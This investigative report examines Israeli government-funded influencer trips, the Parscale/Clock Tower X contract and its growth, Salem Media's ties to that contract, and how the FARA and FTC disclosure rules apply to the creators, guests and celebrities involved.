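The guests got an hour or so with the prime minister, or at least a photograph with him, and some were criticised for it. Families of Israeli hostages were protesting outside the consulate at the time, and social media users accused the guests of ignoring them. Szabo replied that the purpose was to strengthen Jewish advocacy, "not replace the families' struggle", as Ynet's *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* reported. The NELK Boys, pro-Trump YouTubers popular with young men, also drew heavy criticism from their own audience after interviewing Netanyahu on their podcast that July.

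### Delegations in 2025 and 2026

Influencers were only part of a much larger hosting programme. In the summer of 2025 the Foreign Ministry announced "Airbridge to Israel", a 135-million-shekel (about $40 million) plan to bring 400 delegations with more than 5,000 people by the end of the year. JNS's *Israel to combat media bias via flurry of international delegations* reports that the ministry invited about 25 delegations in an average year. Haaretz reported a higher target for the plan, 550 delegations.

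In December the ministry counted 300 delegations and 6,000 participants from 70 countries, so it had brought fewer groups than planned but more people. If it spent the full $40 million, it spent an average of about $6,700 a person. Participants included politicians, clergy, academics and journalists as well as influencers, and more delegations came from the United States than from any other country.

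Quincy traced several contracts for American influencers and media figures:

| Delegation | Time | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| James Maslow's delegation | 2025 | More than $52,000 |
| Influencers from Chicago | July 2025 | $77,000 |
| MAGA influencers, through Israel365 | August 2025 | $93,000 (about $86,000 at the time) |
| Influencers from New York | October 2025 | $75,000 |
| Conservative media figures, through the Orthodox Jewish Chamber of Commerce | Contract signed June 2025 | $120,000 |

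The largest American groups were made up mainly of lawmakers and pastors rather than online celebrities. In September 2025, 250 state lawmakers flew from New York on a chartered plane for a visit that Israel fully funded, according to the Christian broadcaster CBN. In December, more than 1,000 evangelical pastors and influencers came on a trip that the Friends of Zion initiative organised with the Foreign Ministry. The Jewish Chronicle's *It’s the largest group of American Christian leaders to visit Israel* (2025) reports that they met President Isaac Herzog and toured the site of the Nova festival massacre with former hostages.

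The hosts also gave the pastors military briefings and told them not to evangelise in Israel. An invited Texas pastor said after seeing the itinerary that it felt "like an indoctrination trip, not ministry". The organiser, Mike Evans, counted 30,000 social media posts that reached more than 20 million people. That is fewer than 700 people per post if each person saw only one, so most posts probably reached few people outside the pastors' own circles.

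Private groups run similar trips. According to JNS, an organisation called Yalla has brought the actors Noah Schnapp and Torrey DeVitto and the fitness influencer Sommer Ray to Israel. A celebrity's visit is therefore not evidence of a government contract. The Foreign Ministry cited Caitlyn Jenner's visit during the June 2025 war as a model for its programme, but this doesn't establish that the ministry paid for her trip.

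The trips have continued in 2026. Israel Hayom (2026) reported that in August, Jewish content creators with millions of followers between them spent a week touring, volunteering and meeting local communities. The group included Nicole Bendayan, a Canadian who posts about women's health, and some creators who had already moved to Israel. The newspaper contrasted the week's focus on food and daily life with the usual hasbara. In December 2025, the Foreign Ministry had also awarded $150,000 to the America–Israel Friendship League to bring state attorneys general, treasurers and legislators to Israel, and it planned to spend part of its 2026 budget on delegations of influencers and elected officials.

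### Hospitality or payment

Israel's consul general in Los Angeles, Israel Bachar, defends the trips as ordinary diplomacy that works. "Everyone who returns from the country understands better and is more supportive," he told Elia-Shalev in *Will Quadrupling Israel’s PR Budget Help Its Image Woes?*, although "you have to fly out a lot of people". The practice is not new, and AIPAC has organised more than 1,000 trips since 2012. Guests do see real places and meet people they would not have met at home. But Bachar's evidence is weaker than it sounds, because people who accept these invitations are likely to be sympathetic already, as several of the Israel365 guests were.

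Casey Michel, who has written a book on foreign lobbying, objects to the hosts' control. He told Quincy that they largely decide what visitors see, hear and learn for days or weeks. A guest can report honestly on everything they saw and still come home with a one-sided picture. Israel365's choice of speakers and the army's choice of a loading area at Kerem Shalom are examples of this control.

A conservative influencer with knowledge of the trips told Quincy that Israel usually covers flights and accommodation but doesn't pay people directly, so when guests say that Israel isn't paying them, "technically they're not". The influencer spoke anonymously and in general terms, but the published accounts of the Israel365 tour fit this description. Most followers who heard such a denial would probably not guess that the speaker had accepted travel worth several thousand dollars. The simplest remedy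 is for guests to say who paid for the trip, whether or not the law requires it.

Another anonymous influencer, who had been on one of the trips, told Quincy about meeting families whose relatives Hamas had killed. "It kind of radicalizes you," the influencer said, and described wanting to see the other side wiped out. When asked, in effect, whether the hosts intended this, the influencer said, "Maybe, I don't know."

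The same person reported losing 15,000 Instagram followers after posting about the trip. Nobody outside Quincy can check this. Its paper doesn't give the date of the trip or the size of the account, so it's unclear how serious the loss was, and some of those followers may have left for other reasons. But the story is consistent with what happened to Zirkle and the NELK Boys, who spoke or acted under their own names. For an influencer who earns a living from an audience, a free trip to Israel could easily do more harm than good.

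## Brad Parscale, Salem Media and the influencer company he invested in

The Esther Project, the largest known programme for paying American influencers, had a budget of up to $900,000. Clock Tower X, the firm Brad Parscale runs, has a contract worth about 50 times as much. Parscale says he did not hire influencers for Israel, but three people familiar with his campaign told Time magazine that influencers were paid. One influencer has said that he took money to fight antisemitism online. No filing reported so far shows that those payments came from Israel.

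### How $6 million became $46.5 million

Parscale flew to Israel in late 2024 to pitch for the work. According to Ynet's account of the Wall Street Journal's report, he told officials that companies he had built or invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) gives his start date as 18 September 2025.

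Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) summarises Time's July 2026 investigation of the contract. It reports that Clock Tower X promised 100 original pieces of content a month and tens of millions of monthly impressions, mostly among younger people on YouTube, Instagram, TikTok and podcasts. The Quincy Institute adds that the firm was to tailor 80% of the content to Generation Z. The reported terms also cover Salem Media and websites meant to influence chatbots, but not hiring influencers.

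| Date | Document | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Original contract | $6 million, at $1.5 million a month |
| 26 December 2025 | Update to the contract | $9 million |
| 18 May 2026 | Supplemental statement | More than $15 million received |
| 2 June 2026 | Payment schedule, April to October 2026 | $31.5 million, at $4.5 million a month |

The December update is the hardest to interpret. Sludge and Jack Poulson, in *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*, both describe it as raising the total from $6 million to $9 million. But in its next statement, the firm reported receiving more than $15 million, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (2026). That would make sense if the $9 million was added to the original $6 million. Adding the $31.5 million from the June schedule then gives $46.5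 million, which matches Quincy's total and fits the Journal's "more than $45 million".

The contract had therefore grown almost eightfold in less than nine months. Most of the increase came in the schedule that Clock Tower X filed on 7 June, which tripled the original monthly rate and was backdated to 1 April. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* had reported in April that Israel had recently renewed the deal. Time's figure of $1.5 million a month was out of date when the magazine published it.

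Little is known about how much of this money Parscale keeps. The Journal compared his contract with those of other Trump advisers, whom foreign governments typically paid tens of thousands of dollars a month, but those advisers were selling their own services. The Intercept found that Clock Tower X had passed $13 million of its first $15 million to other companies. Parscale owns some of those companies, including an artificial intelligence firm called Eyesover, so he may earn money from the contract in more than one way.

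### Parscale's job at Salem Media

Parscale is also chief strategy officer of Salem Media, a conservative Christian company that owns 82 radio stations as well as websites such as Townhall and RedState. Salem says its sites get 80 million page views a month and its newsletters have 4 million subscribers.

The deliverables in Parscale's original contract with Israel included the "integration of narrative messaging into Salem Media Network properties and aligned distribution channels", as quoted in The American Conservative's *FARA Filing Shows Plans to Promote Pro-Israel Messaging at Conservative Salem Media*. Ynet's version, "integrating narrative messages into Salem Media assets", is probably the same phrase translated into Hebrew and back.

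The clause is vague because a "property" could be a radio show, a newsletter or the advertising space on a website. Responsible Statecraft asked Salem in 2025 whether Clock Tower X would pay it and how Salem would integrate the messages, but got no answer. The American Conservative didn't get one either.

Another Salem executive, Ashley Evdokimo, also works on the Israeli account. She became Salem's vice president for communications in September 2025, the month Israel hired Parscale, and registered as a foreign agent a month later. She and Parscale work together at Campaign Nucleus, his digital strategy company. She was in charge of Salem's communications and working for Israel at a time when reporters were asking Salem about Israel.

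Parscale has a conflict of interest because he helps set Salem's strategy while a foreign government pays his firm to get its messages into Salem's output. Steve Bannon, a rival podcaster, asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the second-largest conservative talk network. That exaggerates Parscale's role, since Salem's chief executive is David Santrella.

### Advertising, paid hosts and hosts who already agree

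Clock Tower X bought advertising from Salem. Its supplemental statement lists more than $500,000 for advertisements, paid to a Salem subsidiary, Salem Media Representatives. That is a little over 3% of the money Clock Tower X had received by then. Salem and Parscale told the Journal that the money paid for online advertising.

There is no evidence that anyone paid Salem's hosts to say anything about Israel. The Journal named Hugh Hewitt, Scott Jennings and Lara Trump, the president's daughter-in-law, as Salem hosts. Salem and Parscale replied that they do not pay hosts to say anything specific about Israel, and Santrella said the hosts had built their careers on "saying exactly what they think". The phrase "anything specific" does not clearly rule out paid advertisements, which talk show hosts often read aloud themselves. But nobody has reported that any of the three read one for Israel or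 received any of its money.

Many of Salem's hosts have supported Israel for years, so their output is a poor guide to what the contract bought. The American Conservative, which opposes Israel's influence on US policy, discussed Dinesh D'Souza and Josh Hammer at length in its article on the Salem clause. Both are firmly pro-Israel, but the magazine's examples, a post on X and a Daily Mail article, did not appear on Salem outlets. Salem's reply about its hosts also applies to these two, and the magazine offers no evidence against it.

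None of the reports identifies a host whose coverage changed after September 2025, a script, or a payment, any of which would be better evidence.

Salem's owners also have their own reasons to support Israel, so an advertising order of $500,000 is unlikely to have changed the company's politics. In May 2026 WaterStone, a Colorado nonprofit that already held 49.5% of the votes in Salem, announced that it would buy the rest. WaterStone's largest institutional donor, which gave it $70 million in 2025, is a foundation led by Tim Dunn, a Texas oil billionaire and evangelical preacher who chairs the Christian advisory board of the Israel Allies Foundation.

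The stronger worry about Salem is that a presenter who had begun to doubt the case for supporting Israel might keep quiet, even if nobody paid them to, knowing that a senior executive was working for the Israeli government. There is no sign that this has happened, though filings would not show it if it had.

### Influenceable

Parscale has invested in Influenceable LLC. Ynet's English article calls it "Influentable", which is probably another effect of translation. In Texas, a political action committee reported giving $18,000 to "Influencable LLC", which the Texas Tribune's *Gen Z influencers, quietly recruited by a company with deep GOP ties* (2023) cautiously describes as a similarly named company. It is worth searching the public record under all three spellings.

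Influenceable registered in Delaware in August 2022. Its chief executive, Camron Rafizadeh, had earlier founded Today Is America, an "anti-woke" social media company, with his brother Liam. Influenceable recruits young conservatives to promote films and political causes. The Texas Tribune found that it did so without disclosing its business relationship with them.

Screenshots of its recruitment messages from 2023 show that the company offered influencers $50 to share a particular post by a given date and included a link to a payment site. One of the posts came from Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, whom the state's House had impeached that May. In the 48 hours before the impeachment vote, at least six people who later attended an Influenceable event had published very similar posts defending him. Most of the leading influencers whose accounts the newspaper checked had rarely or never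 mentioned Paxton before.

Parscale had ties to the company by then. Influenceable advertised a partnership with Campaign Nucleus, and he and Dunn both spoke at its event in Fort Worth in June 2023. Neither man responded to the Tribune. The newspaper didn't describe Parscale as an investor, so his investment may have come later.

Xaviaer DuRousseau, who joined the Israel365 tour in 2025, also attended the Fort Worth event and called himself a "BIG Influenceable guy" in an online comment. His connection to both groups is a reason to ask whether Influenceable had a part in Israel's outreach, but it is not evidence that it did, because both were looking for young conservatives with large followings, and the number of such people is limited.

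### Did Israeli money pay influencers?

Time's three sources said influencers received suggested wording in private group chats and were paid by the reach and engagement of their posts. This resembles what Influenceable did in 2023, except that Influenceable offered a flat fee. Payment by reach would also have suited Clock Tower X, which had promised Havas a certain number of impressions. But Ynet's summary of Time's report does not mention Influenceable, and other companies could easily use the same methods.

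The only influencer named in that summary is Eyal Yakoby, who posts on X. He told Time that he was paid to combat antisemitism online and never to promote a view he did not already hold. He described the arrangement as "more like a collaboration" than representation by an agency. As with Salem's hosts, he can believe everything he posts and still be part of a paid campaign, which his followers might want to know.

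It isn't clear who paid Yakoby. Clock Tower X's official task is a nationwide campaign "to combat anti-Semitism", which matches Yakoby's description of his work. But Parscale told the *Washington Examiner* that he began his own effort three years ago, before Israel hired him, because he saw hatred of Jews rising (*Washington Examiner*, "Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign").

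He may have had private money for that work. He and Dunn also set up the Florida branch of a company called Jackson Parker in early 2025. One of its job advertisements describes a mission of fighting antisemitism and improving public understanding of Israel.

Parscale's denial and the account given to Time could therefore both be true. A private backer may have paid the influencers, or one of Clock Tower X's subcontractors may have hired them, in which case Parscale could say that he had not. If a subcontractor paid them, the money most likely came through Mike Shields's firm, Portman Road Strategies, whose spending is not public.

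Only the Journal reported a plain denial from Parscale that he had hired influencers for Israel. He was less direct with Time, saying that he had never funded or organised any effort to undermine President Trump, and that paying Trump's supporters to back Israel would be like paying "the sun to rise". The first statement is about the campaign's aim, and the second gives a reason why payment would be unnecessary.

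The filings neither confirm nor refute it. The Intercept searched the May statement for companies linked to Parscale and named several, but not Influenceable. This is moderately good evidence that Clock Tower X had not paid Influenceable directly by then, since a reporter would have had every reason to mention it. It is weaker evidence against small payments made through someone else, and at Influenceable's 2023 rate, $100,000 would buy 2,000 posts.

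The May statement also came too early to cover the posts that caused the most trouble. After the United States and Iran agreed to a temporary ceasefire on 17 June 2026, a senior US official noticed several pro-Trump influencers criticising it in almost identical words and concluded that they were probably coordinating. Similar wording is decent evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show who organised it or whether anyone paid. Clock Tower X's next supplemental statement, which should cover that summer, would be more useful. The June schedule won't help much, because it describes every monthly payment only as "Digital Advertising".

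Vice President Vance went further than the official, saying that influencers paid through the campaign had attacked both him and the peace talks. He referred to Time's article when he said this, so his remark may not be independent confirmation, although he could also have seen government information. His office declined to comment to the Washington Examiner. Parscale told the newspaper there was not "a single shred of evidence" that he had acted against the administration, and said he had disclosed everything he did under FARA.

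### Complaints, and work that continued

Some Israeli officials were unhappy as well. "We are pissed at Brad Parscale," one of them told Time, complaining that Israel had paid him a lot of money and that things had "only gotten worse". Support for Israel among young Republicans had kept falling, though the war with Iran makes it hard to know how much of the decline was his fault.

The official spoke to Time anonymously. Six weeks earlier, Havas had agreed to pay Clock Tower X three times its original monthly rate. The officials who approved the money may have disagreed with the anonymous official, or they may have shared the disappointment and decided that the campaign needed to be bigger.

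Clock Tower X kept up its pace after the article. The U.S. Department of Justice index lists 16 filings of campaign material from the firm in July, and on 31 July three more people registered to work on the account. An advertisement the firm filed on 3 August (Clock Tower X, 2026) has the slogan "Strong allies. Safer America." and the required FARA label. In early October, YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) still gave the contract's value as $46.5 million.

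The last payment in the June schedule was for October 2026. If Havas has extended the contract since then, Clock Tower X must file the new terms with the Justice Department.

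## What influencers had to disclose and what they did disclose

An American influencer who knowingly takes Israeli government money to argue Israel's case online almost certainly has to register under FARA and label the posts, even if the money passes through several companies first. None of the Esther Project's influencers is known to have registered. The law is much less clear about someone who accepts only a free trip, and it requires nothing of a celebrity whose name only appears in a contractor's plan.

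### A creator paid to post

Suppose Bridges Partners pays a creator in Ohio to post a video defending Israel's conduct in Gaza. The creator is an agent if they act at a foreign government's request or direction and do at least one of the activities the Act lists.

According to the Department of Justice's *Frequently Asked Questions*, acting "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal is enough, so the creator doesn't need to be an employee. The bar for a "request" is low, but not every appeal meets it. In a 1982 case about an Irish-American fundraising group, a federal appeals court wrote that a request falls somewhere between a command and a plea. The court considered how specifically the foreign principal had identified the people and the action it wanted. A paid order for five posts from a named creator easily meets that test.

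Working through Bridges Partners and Havas doesn't exempt the creator from the Act, which also covers people who act for someone whose work a foreign government finances or directs "in whole or in major part". Bridges Partners fits that description well, since the Esther Project is its only known business.

One activity on the list is enough, according to *What is FARA?*, a guide on the legal reference site FARA.us. The Gaza video would probably count as political activity because its purpose is to influence the American public about a foreign government's interests. It would also make the creator a "publicity agent", which the guide defines as someone who publishes or disseminates information for a foreign principal. A video about a bakery in Tel Aviv is a harder case. It takes no position on any policy, but the definition of a publicity agent isn't limited to political information.

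### Whether an exemption applies

The creator could still use one of the Act's exemptions to avoid registering, but would have to prove that it applied. The commercial exemption covers private, nonpolitical business, but not work that a foreign government directs or that directly promotes that government's political interests. An evangelical creator might try to claim the exemption for religious, academic and artistic pursuits, but anyone who engages in political activity for the foreign principal loses it. The humanitarian exemption covers only fundraising, so Yoav Davis's "hostage and humanitarian awareness" work would not qualify.

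The Act exempts certain work for governments whose defence the president considers vital to that of the United States, but the Department of Justice says that no government, including Israel's, currently has this designation. The Act also excludes American news organisations that do genuine journalism, unless a foreign government finances or directs them.

There is more room for argument about tourism and similar soft subjects. At a conference of FARA lawyers in December 2025, participants said that advertisers and influencers had no clear guidance on how the Act applies to modern social media, or on the exemption for work that does not mainly serve foreign interests (Arnold & Porter's *The FARA Bar Meets for ACI’s 7th National Forum on FARA* (2025)). A creator or agency in doubt can ask the Justice Department for a formal opinion on a planned arrangement. The request costs $96, a small expense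 for a campaign with a budget of up to $900,000, and the department tries to answer within 30 days.

### What the creator must file and show

The creator can comply most simply by filing a short-form registration under Bridges Partners. The Justice Department requires one from every partner, employee or agent of a registered firm who helps carry out the foreign client's work, except clerical staff. If the creator's pay changes, they must file a new form within ten days. A creator who works independently could instead register directly, which costs $305 for each foreign client and requires filing exhibits and a statement every six months.

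Each post needs the FARA label, and the creator must file a copy with the Justice Department within 48 hours, according to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty-First Century*. The public should therefore be able to find a compliant post both on the creator's account and in the department's files. Judging by the numbering in the U.S. Department of Justice index, the firm Clock Tower X had filed about 170 batches of campaign material by early August 2026.

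FARA experts told Responsible Statecraft that influencers could put the label in the post or on their profile. Rod Blagojevich, a former governor of Illinois, labels posts on X that he makes for the Republic of Srpska, the Serb-run part of Bosnia. A label on a profile is much less useful, because most people who see a short video in their feed never open the profile.

The Justice Department proposed more specific rules in January 2025. According to FARA.us' *DOJ Finally Publishes Proposed Revisions to FARA Regulations*, videos would need the label at the beginning and end, and social media profiles would need the label and a link to the agent's registration. Every label would have to include the registration number and the foreign client's country. These rules were not in force when the Esther Project was due to run.

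In early October 2025, Responsible Statecraft searched X, TikTok and Instagram for the standard label naming Bridges Partners and found no immediate results. The search could have missed a label inside a video, or one that named the creator instead of the firm. It would also have found nothing if the project had not yet published any posts.

### A guest on a free trip

A free trip can be worth as much as a fee, but whether the guest is an agent depends more on what the host asked for in return. If Israel365 had offered flights and a hotel on condition that guests publish ten favourable posts each, they would be in much the same position as the paid creator. If the host only hoped that guests would like what they saw, a guest who went home and praised Israel would probably be speaking for themselves.

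The published accounts of the August 2025 tour don't mention a required number of posts or a script. The Foreign Ministry plainly wanted favourable coverage, and the organisers chose guests with that in mind, but wanting coverage is not the same as requesting it. On this evidence, most of the guests probably did not have to register. A written agreement or a message asking for particular posts could change that.

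The army's Gaza visits are a closer case, because the army insisted on clearing visitors' posts, which gave it some control over the content. But being able to block footage for security reasons is different from asking visitors to publish it. The declared purpose of the Diaspora Affairs Ministry's visit was to answer Hamas's "hunger campaign", so an invitation asking guests to help with this would be stronger evidence of a request.

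Where the guest posts from may matter too. The Act covers people who act within the United States, and it's unclear whether that includes an American who uploads a video from the Golan Heights for followers at home. There is much less doubt if the guest keeps posting at the host's request after returning.

Netanyahu's meeting in New York, which Responsible Statecraft says a group called Generation Zion arranged, did take place in the United States. His call to fight back through influencers was closer to a request than a public speech would be, but he named no particular post or task, so attending was probably not enough to make someone an agent.

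The case for registration is stronger for some organisations that host these trips. In September 2025 Israel paid $700,000 to Eagles' Wings, an evangelical ministry in New York, for music festivals, advocacy events and delegations of Christian influencers, according to the Quincy Institute. The contract set aside $245,000 of this for a week of lobbying on Capitol Hill. Eagles' Wings has not registered. Craig Holman of Public Citizen has said it should, which is hard to dispute given the money for lobbying.

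### A celebrity on a list

Chris Pratt and Steph Curry did not meet the first part of the test because the government had not asked them for anything. Being named on a contractor's slide did not make them agents. Neither man had to register, publish a denial or label anything, and the same would be true if someone had approached them and they had declined.

A celebrity who accepted would face the same rules as the creator in Ohio.

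### The complaint to the Justice Department

In November 2025 Public Citizen and the Quincy Institute wrote to John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security. Public Citizen's *FARA Complaint Alleges U.S-Based Social Media Influencers Are Acting as Agents* contains the full letter. The groups argue that Israel is a foreign principal, that it directs and pays the influencers through Bridges Partners and Havas, and that posts designed to change American opinion of Israel are political activity. They conclude that 14 to 18 influencers broke the law by not registering within ten days, and that Bridges Partners made this worse by not naming them.

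The groups asked the department to make Bridges Partners amend its filings to include the names, addresses and contracts of everyone it paid to perform services for the ministry. They did not ask for prosecutions, and they accused no individual because they didn't know who the influencers were. Publishing addresses could expose people to harassment, given how angry the argument over Israel has become, and the public would learn most of what it needs from the names and contracts.

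No response to the complaint is publicly known. The Department of Justice treats investigations as confidential and does not give updates on the submissions it receives, so its silence doesn't mean it rejected the complaint. It could have sent Bridges Partners a letter of inquiry without announcing it. Officials can also inspect a registered firm's books, which must include contracts, payments and the names of its agents, so they could learn who the influencers were without the public finding out. The Quincy Institute reported in its 2026 paper that none of the influencers had registered.

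### How well the complaint holds up

The groups' legal argument is stronger than their factual evidence. They assume that Bridges Partners was already paying the 14 to 18 influencers, but that number comes from the firm's plan, and the early payments that journalists found went mostly to consultants. Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US* reported that the cohort had been posting for five months but did not identify any posts. If the project fell behind schedule or recruited only a few people, there were fewer violations than the groups allege, and possibly none. Opening the firm's records would settle this, which is a reason to grant the request.

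Bridges Partners would have a poor defence if it called its work "cultural interchange", the purpose that Middle East Eye quotes from its disclosure form. The Act has no general exemption for culture, and one of the roles it covers, the "information-service employee", includes people who publish information about a foreign country's cultural benefits or advantages, according to FARA.us. Uri Steinberg had also declared his own services political, and by registering, the firm had in effect accepted that the Act covered its work.

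Some of the people Bridges Partners paid may only have given advice, in which case they had no posts to label. They may still have had to register, since the short-form rule covers any agent who helps carry out the work, whether or not they post. A consultant who recruited influencers for the campaign would probably have to file, but one who gave general advice about Facebook might not. Show Faith by Works seems to have read the rule broadly, because its Bible teacher and its writer both registered.

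By November 2025, Steinberg was still the only person registered for Bridges Partners. Yair Levi owns the other half of the company and would also have to file if he did more than own his share. The groups did not raise Levi's role in their letter, but it is easier to check than anything about the influencers.

In the influencers' defense, some may not have known who was paying. An agency could have offered them a "pro-Israel campaign" without mentioning the Foreign Ministry. A similar case involved Tenet Media, a Tennessee company. According to a September 2024 indictment, two employees of the Russian broadcaster RT secretly used it to fund well-known American commentators. The commentators said they had not known where the money came from, and prosecutors charged the RT employees, not the commentators.

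A creator deceived in this way would have a good defence against criminal charges, which require a wilful violation. Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute limited his argument to influencers who were "knowingly accepting money from the Israeli government". This defence would not help Bridges Partners, which knew who its client was, and it became less plausible for the influencers after October 2025, when the project was widely reported.

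The Act has no exemption for agents who already believed what they posted. Influencers often say they did, which may well be true and may matter to their followers. Israel's supporters are free to defend it without registering if nobody asked them to post.

The broadest objection is to the Act itself. The law firm Covington's *FARA* (2026) warns that, read literally, the Act could require registration even for some routine work by charities, universities and think tanks. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL (2026)) adds that much of the Act's language is vague and that courts have seldom interpreted it. These are good reasons for caution about applying the Act to free trips and unpaid cooperation. They are much less persuasive for a creator whom a government pays to post its message, because that is close to the propaganda Congress had in mind in 1938.

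### The Federal Trade Commission's endorsement rules

Most influencers know a different set of disclosure rules, which lead them to label product posts "ad" or "paid partnership." These rules come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a ban on deceptive practices in commerce. Its Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how it applies that ban to advertising. An endorser must disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement. Such connections include payment, free products and travel. The disclosure must be hard to miss, so a line on the creator's profile usually isn't enough.

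The FTC's rules are stricter than FARA in that they clearly cover gifts and apply whether or not the sponsor asked for a post. If they applied to political messages, many guests on Israel's free trips would have to disclose who paid.

But the FTC's guides cover advertising for products, services, brands, companies and industries, and a video arguing that the United States should keep arming Israel isn't trying to sell anything. American courts also protect political speech more strongly than commercial speech, so the FTC would face a serious First Amendment challenge if it tried to police such a video. A creator who recommends a Jerusalem hotel should disclose that the room was free, but one who stays in the same room and posts only about the war probably has no such duty under the FTC's rules.

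The two sets of rules overlap mainly in tourism. A paid post that urges followers to book a holiday in Israel looks like ordinary advertising, but both sets could apply if a government ministry paid for it. Freeman called the FARA label "basically the foreign influence equivalent" of a sponsorship tag. That fairly describes its purpose, but the label must also identify the agent and the foreign principal, so writing "ad" would not satisfy both sets of rules.

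### Enforcement since February 2025

A wilful failure to register is punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. Leaving off the label is punishable by up to six months in prison and a fine of up to $5,000. An influencer is very unlikely to face either punishment under current policy.

In a memo quoted by Arnold & Porter, Pam Bondi told prosecutors on 5 February 2025, her first day as attorney general, to limit criminal FARA cases to conduct resembling "traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She told the Justice Department's FARA Unit to focus on civil enforcement, new rules and public guidance. Posting videos for undisclosed payment bears little resemblance to espionage. But the memo didn't change FARA's requirements, and the department can still ask a court to order someone to register.

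Prosecutors charged Congressman Henry Cuellar in 2024 with offences that included acting as a foreign agent while in public office. They later asked to drop the FARA-related charges because of the memo, and a judge agreed in August 2025, according to FARA.us. If the department would not pursue those charges against a member of Congress, it seems unlikely to prosecute someone over a few Instagram posts.

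Policy has been less consistent since then. In September 2025 President Trump issued a memorandum that made FARA investigations of certain non-governmental organisations and Americans with close foreign ties a priority, as part of a campaign against political violence. But Bondi did not include FARA in her list of laws for prosecutors to keep in mind when carrying it out. Around the same time the department posted 17 new advisory opinions on the Act and then took them down, according to Covington's blog Inside Political Law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA's Reach*, the department kept trying in recent opinions to narrow the exemptions and still pursued criminal cases over traditional espionage.

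In August 2026, less than a week after Todd Blanche became attorney general, the Justice Department announced that it was considering a final version of its long-delayed rule on labels, with "many, but not all, of" the January 2025 proposals. Covington's *DOJ Signals it will Move Forward with Significant Revisions to FARA Regulations* (2026) reports that the rule should clarify how to label digital media and widen exemptions that companies and law firms often use. The wider exemptions would probably not help an influencer working for a foreign government much, but clearer labelling rules would make it harder to claim confusion about the requirements. The department has not given a publication date.

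On 24 August 2026, two Republicans and two Democrats in Congress introduced the Foreign Propaganda Disclosure Act, which would add social media influencers to the definition of a publicity agent. *Rep. Anna Paulina Luna Introduces Bipartisan Bill Requiring Influencers to Disclose Payments* (2026), from Luna's office, defines an influencer as anyone with a monetised social media account. The sponsors did not name any influencers or governments, but Jewish Insider's *Bipartisan group introduces bill to make influencers register under FARA* (2026) linked the bill to suspicions about Qatari, Turkish, Ukrainian and Israeli influence.

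The bill would change less than its title suggests. IANS's *US bill targets foreign-paid influencers* points out that an influencer who earns money online would still have to act for a foreign principal to count as a foreign agent. The existing definition of a publicity agent seems to cover a creator who posts for a government. The bill would remove any doubt about that, but it would not settle when a free trip amounts to a request. It is also unclear whether "monetised" includes a creator paid by sponsors but not by the platform. There is no sign that the House has voted on the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

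On 16 September 2026 the Justice Department issued an unusual press release warning of civil and criminal liability for unregistered agents. It mentioned "undisclosed agents, intermediaries, false affiliations, covert funding", which could easily describe influencers paid through a chain of subcontractors. The law firm Wiley wrote in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* that more enforcement might follow, but that there had been relatively little over the past year.

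Cohen, Petersen and Burbage, in *DOJ Tightens FARA Enforcement*, describe the Justice Department's approach as "increasingly aggressive". Their firm, Holtzman Vogel, has advised Show Faith by Works. Law firms earn money from clients who worry about compliance, so their warnings are weaker evidence than an actual case. By early December 2026, the department was not publicly known to have acted against any influencer over work for Israel.

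Contractors have kept registering despite the low risk of prosecution. *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'* (Shaw, 2026) reports that Starboard, a Trump fundraising vendor that runs a network of conservative news sites, filed papers on 28 October 2026 for a $500,000 Israeli campaign. Any articles Starboard publishes on those sites for the campaign will need the FARA label.

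### Disclosure in each effort

In this table, "none known" means that no registration has come to light. It does not imply that the person had to register.

| Effort | What the contractor or host filed | What the influencer or celebrity filed | What the audience was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show Faith by Works' celebrity list | The full plan, including the names | Nothing, and nothing was due | No endorsement is known |
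| Show Faith by Works' Bible study and museum | Registration, a six-monthly statement and copies of printed material | The study's presenter filed a short form | A label names the Foreign Ministry |
| Esther Project | Registration, work order, budget and early payments, but no influencers' names | None known | No labelled post found in October 2025 |
| Yoav Davis and Jews of NY | Registration and two contracts, more than 19 months after the work was agreed | Davis registered his company; the influencers he was to manage are unnamed | Davis does not disclose whether Israel paid for his posts |
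| Genesis 21 Consulting | Registration and a summary of an oral agreement | None known | No influencer post is known |
| Payment to the Rouses' company | $4,500 for "strategic marketing promotion" | None known | It is not known whether the money bought any posts |
| Israel365 tour | An Israeli procurement document; no FARA filing is known | None known | Guests posted about the trip; the ministry's funding emerged through Israeli records and the press |
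| James Maslow's delegation | An entry in the Foreign Ministry's spending reports | None known | No statement about the funding is known |
| Visits to Gaza's aid sites | No FARA filing is known | None known | Fischberger told readers he had embedded with the army, but not that it had invited him |
| Clock Tower X | Registration, contracts, spending and campaign material | Staff filed short forms; Parscale denies hiring influencers | Labels appear on filed advertisements and web pages, but apparently not on the text messages |
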